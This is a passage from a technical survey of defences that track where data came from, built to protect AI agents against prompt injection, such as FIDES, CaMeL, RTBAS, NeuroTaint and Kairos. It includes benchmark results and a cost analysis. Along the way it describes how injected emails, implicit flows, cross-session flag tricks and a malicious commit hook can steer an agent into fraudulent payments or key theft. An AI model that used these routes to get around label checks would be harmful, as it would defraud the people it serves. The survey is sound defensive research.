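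FIDES also assumes that the user's messages, the developer's instructions, the language model and the tool descriptions are trusted. These start with the most permissive label unless the developer sets another. A supplier's email pasted into the user's message would therefore count as trusted unless the application labelled the pasted part separately. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), which builds on FIDES, keeps the assumptions about the user and the model, and also assumes that the code inside the tools is trusted.

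The assumption about tool descriptions is risky for an agent that connects to other people's servers. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, consider an attacker who controls a tool's name or description and uses it to steer the planner before any tool has run. They offer a mode that hides the installed tools from the planner. The planner works out what abilities the task needs from the user's request, and ordinary software then matches those to real tools. If no tool fits, the task fails, which happened often enough in their tests to be the main limit on this mode.

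### CaMeL: writing the program first

FIDES returns to its planner after every tool call. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning from reading tool results more strictly. As Girrens and Wang describe it, a privileged model receives only the user's request and translates it into a program. A quarantined model interprets whatever the tools return, but it cannot change the program, and the privileged model never receives the values that the program handles. An email that tells the agent to forward the mailbox to a stranger has no effect on the program, because the privileged model wrote it before the agent read the email.

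For "pay invoice 118", the program might find the supplier's email, have the quarantined model extract the amount and the account number, and call the payment tool with both. An attacker's email with a false account number will redirect the money without changing any of these steps.

CaMeL therefore tags each value with where it came from and who may receive it. Before a tool runs, the software checks its arguments' tags against that tool's policy. The payment tool's policy could require the account number to come from the company's supplier register. The number from the email would fail this check, even though the number itself looks normal.

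Such policies can make distinctions that two levels of trust cannot. For example, a policy could accept a supplier's email as a source for an invoice number but not for an account number. However, as Girrens and Wang point out, the guarantee depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for every tool.

A policy's wording also determines how it treats a value with no tag. The rule "The account number must come from the supplier register" fails closed, rejecting a number of unknown origin because it cannot meet the condition. If the rule is instead "The account number must not come from an email", it fails open and accepts the same number, because nothing shows that the condition was broken. Both rules accept numbers tagged as coming from the register and reject those tagged as coming from an email, so tests using only tagged numbers from these two sources would not reveal the difference.

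Planning first makes an agent less flexible. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. No program written from that request alone can contain the right steps, because the steps are in the app. FIDES can let its planner read the list, which taints the planner's context, or have the quarantined model choose from a fixed set of tasks.

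Girrens and Wang extend the approach to agents that keep data between requests. In their example, an agent retrieves an invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay that invoice. If Tuesday's planner could read the stored invoice, an instruction hidden in it could still change the plan. SPA therefore shows the planner only a description of the stored data. It loads the invoice itself when the plan runs, with Monday's label still attached.

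SPA also checks the whole plan before any tool runs. If the plan fails, SPA ends the request without returning the reason to the planner, so the planner can't keep revising an unsafe plan until some version passes.

### When untrusted text changes a choice

Copying is the easy case for any of these systems, because the copied words can carry a label with them. It is harder when untrusted text changes what the agent does and none of its words survive. Denning called this implicit flow. Denning and Denning give a short example, in which *x* is either 0 or 1:

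y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0

The program never copies *x* into *y*, but at the end the two are equal.

Now suppose the user tells the accounts assistant to pay invoice 118 to the account on file if the supplier confirms delivery. The amount and account number both come from the company's records, so a check that looked only at the labels of the payment tool's arguments would find nothing wrong. But the supplier, through the email, still decides whether the payment happens.

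The 1977 MITRE integrity report covers this case by defining observing information as testing it in a way that leads to a choice between different states. A program's level therefore falls even if it copies nothing. The context label in FIDES works the same way. If the planner reads the supplier's email, everything it does afterwards is untrusted. In SPA, a tool may run only if both its inputs and the condition that led to the call are trusted enough, so the payment would need a policy that accepts the supplier's influence.

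The typed answers in FIDES are a deliberate gap in this protection. Accepting an untrusted yes or no limits the supplier to one bit, but one bit is enough to release a £200,000 payment. Ten such answers can distinguish 1,024 cases, and the label doesn't record how many the planner has seen, because joining two yes/no types gives yes/no again. A developer who accepts these answers should consider the worst that a combination of them could do, and prevent them from triggering the largest payments.

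An action that doesn't happen can carry influence too. Denning discusses a small program by Fenton that defeats a system which updates labels only when something is written. An accounts assistant could reproduce it as follows:

1. The "hold" flag for invoice 118 starts as off, with a trusted label.
2. If the supplier's email does not confirm delivery, the assistant turns the flag on, and the flag becomes untrusted.
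3. If the flag is off, the assistant pays.

When the email confirms delivery, the flag stays off and trusted. The payment therefore appears to depend only on trusted information, even though the email determined whether it went ahead. In a single conversation, a context label would catch this because the planner has read the email. But Denning shows that the problem returns when the program is split between two processes, even if neither process's label can ever drop to a less restricted class, because the second process starts afresh. An assistant that reads email on Monday and pays unflagged invoices in a new session on Tuesday has the same weakness.

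One of Denning's remedies is to examine the whole program in advance and update the label of everything a branch could change, whether or not the branch runs. Software can do this for a plan written beforehand, but not for a planner that decides each step as it goes. For the two sessions, a simple fix is to have Monday's session always write the flag, on or off, so that the flag always carries the email's label.

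Denning and Denning show that finding exactly the flows that matter is undecidable, meaning that no program can do it in every case, so a safe checker has to reject some harmless programs. Language models make this worse because nobody can reliably determine which parts of a prompt affected the output, so systems usually assume that all of them did. Zhang's Agent libOS, for example, never drops a label merely because the model seems to have ignored an input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the result label explosion, in which everything ends up with every label and the labels stop being useful.

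Some researchers try to be more selective. Costa and colleagues describe a method that looks for the messages that influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. The discarded messages can't directly affect the new response, though they may have affected which messages the method kept. RTBAS estimates influence from the model's internal attention or by asking a second model. Wang and colleagues describe NeuroTaint as following taint through both models and ordinary code. An estimate of influence can make an agent more useful, but a guarantee based on it is only as reliable as the estimate.

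### Endorsement, and why a signature isn't enough

An accounts assistant that never acted on untrusted data could not pay a new invoice, because the amount always comes from the supplier. Real systems therefore need exceptions. Endorsement is a deliberate, recorded decision to treat particular untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. For example, the finance director could compare the £480 on invoice 118 with the original order and endorse that amount for that payment. The endorsement wouldn't cover the new account number in the same email.

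Mail servers can often verify that an email really came from the supplier's domain, and a maintainer can sign a change to a software project. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that such evidence could justify a more generous policy, but argues that it must not confer trust by itself, because authentication proves origin and not safety or correctness. A genuine supplier can send a wrong bill, and a thief who has taken over the supplier's mailbox can send emails that pass the same check. When Google's adk-bot repeated a stranger's words, it posted them from its own account.

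Authentication is still useful because it identifies whose authority the system should consider. An authenticated email could be enough to update a supplier's phone number, while an unauthenticated one would need a person to check it. But someone has to write the policy that connects the identity with the permission.

Checking the format of data has a similar limit. Software can ensure that an answer contains only a valid account number, so it cannot carry hidden instructions, but the number can still be the attacker's. Kravchenko and colleagues make this point about their own system, in which a temporary branch of the agent reads untrusted text and returns one of a fixed set of values. A manipulated branch can still return a false value. Likewise, a filter that finds no prompt injection in a document provides no evidence that the document's figures are right.

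The scope of an endorsement matters as much as the evidence for it. An exception can either change the data's label or leave the label alone and approve one action. If the director's approval relabeled the whole note about invoice 118 as trusted, the note would stay trusted in every later task, and a summary of it would also be trusted, because T ⊔ T = T. In APPA, which takes the second approach, an authority (a fixed rule, a person or a second model) approves one exact call within limits set in advance. The data stays untrusted, and the next payment needs its own approval.

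In Zhang's system, clearing data for release doesn't raise its integrity. Changing the integrity of a stored item requires a special permission for that item, which the model's memory tools cannot request. So even if an attacker persuades the assistant that a note deserves more trust, the assistant cannot change the note's integrity label.

Costa and colleagues describe a policy called robust declassification, which lets an agent make an exception and send data to people outside the data's list of readers only if the decision to send it came from a trusted context. An injected instruction therefore cannot trigger the release. Microsoft applies this to a tool that posts messages in a chat channel. The tool posts the message if the context is trusted or if every member of the channel may already read the content. Otherwise, it asks the user, naming the people who would newly see the content.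 An endorsement screen for payments could likewise highlight what is new, such as an account number that differs from the one on file.

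## What tests of origin-tracking defences show and what distrust costs

A system that tracks origin can block fraudulent payments, but it can also block legitimate ones or repeatedly interrupt someone to ask for approval. Most published tests measure this trade-off with AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel, office and Slack messaging tools.

### What AgentDojo measures

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, such as booking a restaurant that meets certain dietary needs. It also has attacker goals, such as leaking the user's private data, and hides instructions for achieving them in material the agent reads during the task. As Zhong, Chen and colleagues explain in *RTBAS* (2025), AgentDojo pairs each task with every attacker goal in the same group of tools, which gives 629 attack cases. These cases share only 27 attacker goals, so they are less varied than a reader might expect from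 the total.

The benchmark has two main measures. Utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes, with or without an attack. Attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Neither measure is enough to judge an agent, because one that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but complete no tasks.

Scores from different papers aren't always comparable. According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), AgentDojo's own scoring counts some attacks as successful if the agent attempts the attacker's tool call, even when a defence blocks it. For default trust, a bigger limit is that the researchers who tested FIDES, RTBAS and Kairos wrote the labels or trust policies themselves. Their results show how the defences perform after careful labelling, but don't cover cases where a developer forgets to label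 a tool.

### What FIDES and CaMeL cost in completed tasks

In 2025, Costa and colleagues reported that no injection in AgentDojo succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks on. With the checks off, attacks succeeded against every planner they tried, including FIDES, so hiding untrusted text was not enough on its own.

Under the same policies, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1. The policies restricted both agents, so these gains don't show how FIDES compares with an unrestricted agent. With the policy checks off, the extra steps for hiding and revealing text reduced utility by 6.3%.

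*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* adds a third measure, the number of times an agent needs a person's approval. Many commercial agents already ask for approval before any consequential action, so a defence that clears some of those actions automatically saves people work. The paper also introduces Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the model about the labels and policies so it can plan around them. The table shows the results with GPT-5, the newest model tested.

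| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals in all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic agent with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia needed about one approval for every eleven completed tasks, while the agent that always asked needed about three for every four tasks. This advantage depends on how well the model plans. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia needed 23.8 approvals and FIDES needed 7.8.

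The AgentDojo runs behind this table contained no attacks, because the researchers assumed that the policy or the person would stop them. The researchers did run attacks on WASP, a benchmark of simulated websites. These attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site, and never diverted Prudentia, which asked for no approvals. But the user tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read untrusted text to decide what to do.

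CaMeL, which writes its program before reading any tool results, is very secure on AgentDojo but completes far fewer tasks than an undefended agent. In tests reported in *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL cut attack success with GPT-4.1 from 47.0% to 0.2%, while task completion without attacks fell from 82.7% to 38.0%. With Qwen3.6-35B, attack success fell from 28.3% to 0.4% and task completion from 87.0% to 40.4%. With Llama 3.3, task completion fell only from 29.8% to 26.5%, because the model completed few tasks even without a defence. Nobody was available to approve blocked calls in these tests, so CaMeL would probably complete more tasks in an office where somebody could approve them.

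CaMeL's principle may also be hard to transfer to agents that work through a command line. *INFUSE* (2026) describes an adaptation of CaMeL that gates shell commands using a policy derived only from the user's request. The adaptation barely changed how often attacks succeeded, though this result doesn't apply to CaMeL itself.

Some recent models are hard to attack even without a defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) extends AgentDojo with an attacker that rewrites its injections to get past a defence. With no defence in place, its attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 34.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash. For a company using a resistant model, origin tracking prevents fewer attacks but may block just as much legitimate work.

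### Asking only when the labels can't clear a call

RTBAS tries to avoid unnecessary blocks by working out which parts of the conversation matter for the next step:

1. The software divides the conversation into regions, each with its own label.
2. A screener selects the regions relevant to the next step. One version asks a second language model. The other uses a small neural network and a model's attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the output.
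3. RTBAS joins the labels of the selected regions, then hides every region whose label is more restrictive than the result.
4. The agent proposes a tool call based on what it can still see.
5. If the joined label satisfies the tool's policy, the call runs. If not, RTBAS asks the user.

If the accounts assistant has read a supplier's newsletter and the clerk then asks it to pay a bill using the company's own records, RTBAS can hide the newsletter and make the payment without asking for confirmation. If the screener wrongly hides something the task needs, the assistant may fail, but the hidden text can't influence the payment. RTBAS can therefore rely on a guess about relevance, because a wrong guess doesn't break its policy.

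Zhong and colleagues report that RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy when they tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. One further case contained a possible injection in text labelled as the user's own, which RTBAS didn't track. Without attacks, utility fell by 10% when RTBAS used a second language model and by 7.4% when it used attention scores. During attacks, the losses were under 1% and about 3%, respectively.

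The loss was larger than average on the Slack tasks, where utility without attacks dropped to 22% with the second model and 33% with attention scores. Many of those tasks involve reading an outside website and acting on it, which the policy restricts. The researchers skipped every call that needed the user's approval instead of simulating an answer. A real user could have approved some of those calls, allowing more tasks to succeed or an attack to go through.

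Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks to test for accidental leaks of private data. Asking before every tool call led to unnecessary questions in 11 tasks. RTBAS asked unnecessary questions in 3 tasks when it used the second model and in 6 when it used attention scores. In 4 tasks, both versions of RTBAS hid private data when they should have asked for permission to use it.

The screening raised the time per banking task from 4.4 seconds to 8.7 with attention scores and 9.7 with the second model. RTBAS also treats any unlabelled region as trusted and public, and a test with complete labels can't measure how many attacks that default would let through.

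### Reconstructing influence after the run

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which reads an agent's logs after a run to work out which untrusted sources influenced which sensitive actions, without blocking any of them. It builds a graph of what the agent read, saved, retrieved and did, including across sessions, then looks for evidence of that influence in the arguments of each sensitive call.

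The software starts with the check that needs the least computation. Where possible, it adds a unique code to incoming text and checks whether the code reappears. It then looks for shared wording and for similar meaning, both in the whole text and in smaller chunks, since comparing a long page as a whole can miss a short injection. If it finds nothing, a language model judges whether the agent would have made the same call had the source contained something neutral. This last step can catch a payment triggered by a supplier's email even when none of the email's words reach the payment tool.

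Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they had written, half of which involved untrusted influence. It missed the influence in 13 of those 200 scenarios and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200. Ten of the misses involved repeated paraphrasing or similar loss of wording, and the other three involved influence on the agent's decision.

A baseline modelled on FIDES made 92 misses and 106 false alarms, but it mostly checked whether a path existed from a source to a sensitive tool. FIDES uses such paths to prevent harm, so it can be right to block one even if no influence occurred. The baseline also flagged nothing in four of the twenty agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its misses. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for NeuroTaint as an audit tool than against FIDES as a preventive defence.

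The agent in the main test used GPT-4.1 mini. When the agent used Claude Opus 4.6 instead, NeuroTaint's detection rate fell to 54.7% of the cases labelled as influence. Part of the drop occurred because Claude refused to act, so the influence never reached a sensitive tool. The lower rate therefore doesn't measure the detector alone.

The audit takes 0.25 seconds per unit of execution and doesn't delay the agent. For the accounts assistant, it could show on Tuesday that Monday's payment depended on a supplier's email, but the money would already be gone. The audit also starts from a list of tools that count as sources, so a tool missing from the list adds no taint. *MemLineage* (2026) warns that NeuroTaint's stored labels have no cryptographic protection, so someone who can write to the memory store could change them.

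### Trusting only values from trusted sources

Kairos runs the agent inside a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, and checks file changes and network requests as they leave it. It needs no access to the agent's internals, and it can check a script the agent wrote as well as an ordinary tool call.

The operator lists the trusted sources, which can include the user's task, and anything not on the list is untrusted. Kairos keeps a set *T* of values that have arrived from trusted sources. If *x* is a value that steers an action, such as a recipient or a command, Kairos trusts it only if:

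norm(*x*) = norm(*t*) for some *t* in *T*

where "norm" removes spaces and differences in capitalisation. An account number from the supplier register would pass, while one found only in an email or an unsigned note would not. The text of a message can be untrusted, because it doesn't decide where the message goes.

Kairos refuses any action the operator has explicitly forbidden. It releases an action if the values that steer it are trusted and the recipient is allowed to receive its data. It holds most other actions while the agent continues with a temporary copy of the files or a stand-in reply, and a person or a second model decides whether to release each one before it becomes irreversible. Kairos can't hold a request for a web page while the agent continues, because the agent needs the page's contents, so the person or model has to decide before the request is sent.

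The delay can produce better evidence. In one example, a coding agent follows an online guide's instruction to install a script that runs whenever someone commits code. Kairos holds the script instead of installing it permanently. When the agent commits its work, the script runs in the temporary copy and tries to send out a private key. Kairos blocks the transfer, and the second model then discards the script.

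With GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, Hempel and colleagues found that Kairos cut attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%. In runs without attacks, utility with Kairos was 85.1%, close to the undefended agent's 82.7%, and the second model wrongly refused one action.

They also tested a strict version that refused everything the policy couldn't clear. Attack success was about the same, but utility fell to 42.7%. This is the clearest measurement here of how much refusing by default reduces utility when the refusals aren't reviewed.

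Even with the second model's check, AutoDojo's adaptive attacker succeeded 8.8% of the time when GPT-4o mini ran the agent, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The attacks that got past the check targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the second model treated the attacker's text in that document as authorised.

Holding an agent's actions can also disrupt longer tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, Kairos completed 37.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their utility, and those with two or more kept 62%.

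Kairos added about 2 milliseconds to each file operation and 1 millisecond to each network request. Calls to the second model increased token use by 17.7% without attacks and 33.6% during attacks. In the security tests, Hempel and colleagues used an adapter for the benchmark's simulated tools and ran each setup once, so the results don't show how the virtual machine performs in an office. Because Kairos matches values, it can't distinguish an attacker's account number from an identical trusted one.

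| | RTBAS | NeuroTaint | Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks or influence | No policy violations on AgentDojo; one possible injection in text labelled as the user's | 13 of 200 cases of influence | 2.7% of AgentDojo attacks; 8.8% of adaptive attacks |
| False blocks or alarms | Utility down 7.4% to 10% without attacks | 16 alarms in 200 harmless scenarios | One wrong refusal in AgentDojo runs without attacks |
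| Delay | Banking tasks take about twice as long | None during the run | About 1 to 2 ms per operation, plus calls to a second model |
| Source nobody has labelled or listed | Trusted | Not tracked | Untrusted |

The tests and models differ between rows, so the rows don't form a ranking. A false alarm from NeuroTaint takes up some of an investigator's time, whereas a false block from RTBAS may stop a task. Kairos has the safest default for actions, but it treats undeclared data as public, so a secret nobody has declared could still leak.

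### Why most of a long session becomes untrusted

All these designs address label spread, often called label creep, which happens because once a context becomes untrusted, it stays untrusted. If one item in twenty is untrusted and the agent reads items at random, the chance that its context is still trusted after forty items is 0.95^40, or about 13%. An assistant that reads email would usually lose its trusted label much sooner.

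Memory extends the problem to later sessions. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes how a single untrusted web excerpt makes everything saved from a session untrusted if the session has only one label. Giving each saved item its own label avoids this, but the software must then work out which sources support each item. An attacker could write text that obscures which sources support an item, so that the software labels it as more trusted than it should be.

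Dividing the work among agents also helps somewhat. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks of 20 tool calls to see how labels spread between agents. The simulation used no language model, and its labels tracked sensitivity rather than integrity, but both kinds of label combine in the same way. Fewer calls became restricted when agents passed information directly to one another than when they passed it through a central agent, which picked up the labels of whatever it relayed.

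Adding agents also reduced the spread, but if every agent is linked directly to every other, the number of links grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, and a company has to monitor each link. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents reduced the spread further. For the accounts assistant, this suggests using one subagent to read email and another to make payments. But even the best layout didn't stop the spread, because some tasks need the restricted information. For example, a payment agent needs to know the invoice amount.

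Software could also track smaller pieces of text or measure how much information passes from one to another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that estimate how much each output reveals about its inputs. These methods could preserve more useful work, but policy writers would then have to decide how much untrusted influence to accept.

### What repeated approval prompts do to people

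When a strict policy blocks a call, the system usually asks the user whether to allow it. As labels spread, it asks more often, which worsens approval fatigue, the unthinking approval that NIST warns about.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about agents and files, and user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, since asking could mean hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. For example, a user asked to approve `python3 setup.py` isn't shown what the script contains. The reports show that switching off prompts can be a reasonable response to a bad design, but they don't show how often approval fails, because people choose which problems to report.

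An "always allow" button reduces interruptions by trusting future actions that the user hasn't seen. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that prompts about single commands are the most common and also tend to give the least information. Standing rules are a more deliberate alternative, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out that a rule set to "ask" still produces a prompt each time.

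*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how easily someone can reverse them and how much harm they could do. The software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and asks about the rest. The accounts assistant could then search freely for an invoice but ask before paying a new account.

Prudentia reduces the number of questions by letting a user endorse data once. For example, a user can approve an email containing ten jobs instead of approving each job. But if the user overlooks a malicious job in the email, the policy will no longer stop it. For payments, endorsing a list of exact amounts and accounts would be safer than endorsing the whole email.

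*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A payment prompt should therefore also show where the account number came from, which makes the answer easier to check.

### When distrust pays

Whether to allow or block a request of unknown origin depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the fraction of such requests that are hostile, *B* the cost of wrongly blocking a legitimate one, and *H* the cost of wrongly allowing a hostile one. The average costs per request are:

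allowing: *pH*

blocking: (1 − *p*)*B*

Allowing is cheaper only if *pH* < (1 − *p*)*B*, which gives:

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*)

Suppose wrongly blocking a payment costs a company $5 in staff time and making a false payment costs it $20,000. All numbers in this example are invented. The company should block requests of unknown origin by default if more than 5 in 20,005 of them, or about 1 in 4,000, are hostile, even if nearly every request it blocks is legitimate.

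Asking a person may be cheaper than allowing or blocking every request. If one request in 1,000 is hostile, allowing them all costs $20 per request on average, and blocking them all costs about $5. Suppose a question takes 50 cents of the director's time, and the director approves every legitimate request but misses 10% of hostile ones. Asking then costs $2.50 per request. If fatigue raises the share of missed attacks to 50%, the cost rises to $10.50. With these numbers, asking costs more than blocking once the director misses more than about 22% of attacks.

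The limit also depends on how well the model resists hostile requests. If the model ignores 98% of them, the average loss from letting one through falls from $20,000 to $400, and the limit rises to about 1 in 81. This holds only if attackers can't keep trying until one request works.

### Why the hostile share can rise

Estimates of *p* from past traffic or from the web are unreliable because attackers choose where to send their requests. Once they learn that a company trusts unlabelled notes, they will try to get text into the notes. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about one web page in 124,000, which is far below 1 in 4,000, but that finding is not enough to justify allowing the payments.

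If the assistant handles 10,000 legitimate unlabelled payment requests a year, *p* stays below the limit with two hostile ones but exceeds it with three, which one person could send in an afternoon.

The effect can also make a strict default look unnecessary. If blocking unlabelled requests makes attacks unprofitable, the company may see almost no attacks and conclude that it can relax the rule, even though the attack rate under a strict rule doesn't predict the rate under a permissive one.

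This objection is weaker for channels that outsiders can't write to, such as a notes file that only the accounts clerk can edit. A company should therefore estimate *p* separately for each channel, starting with who can write to it. It can also reduce false blocks over time, since labelling a tool correctly once prevents repeated ones.

### Reading and paying need different defaults

By the same formula, searches of the company's own records should be allowed by default. If a needless search costs 5 cents and refusing a useful one costs $5, allowing searches is cheaper unless more than 99% of requests are hostile. The accounts assistant can look up invoice 118 in response to an unsigned note, but it should keep the note's text away from the part of the system that makes payments. Otherwise, the search could leave the whole session untrusted.

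Opening an outside web address can send private data to whoever runs the site, because the address can contain that data. The assistant should treat opening one as sending information, even if the tool it uses is called "read".

An unsigned note shouldn't be enough to authorise a payment. The assistant can prepare the transfer, then hold it until someone with authority approves the exact amount and account. A spending limit could justify an exception for small sums. If a false payment could lose at most $20, the threshold would rise from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 5. The limit would have to apply to the total paid on such requests, because otherwise an attacker could ask for $20 a thousand times.
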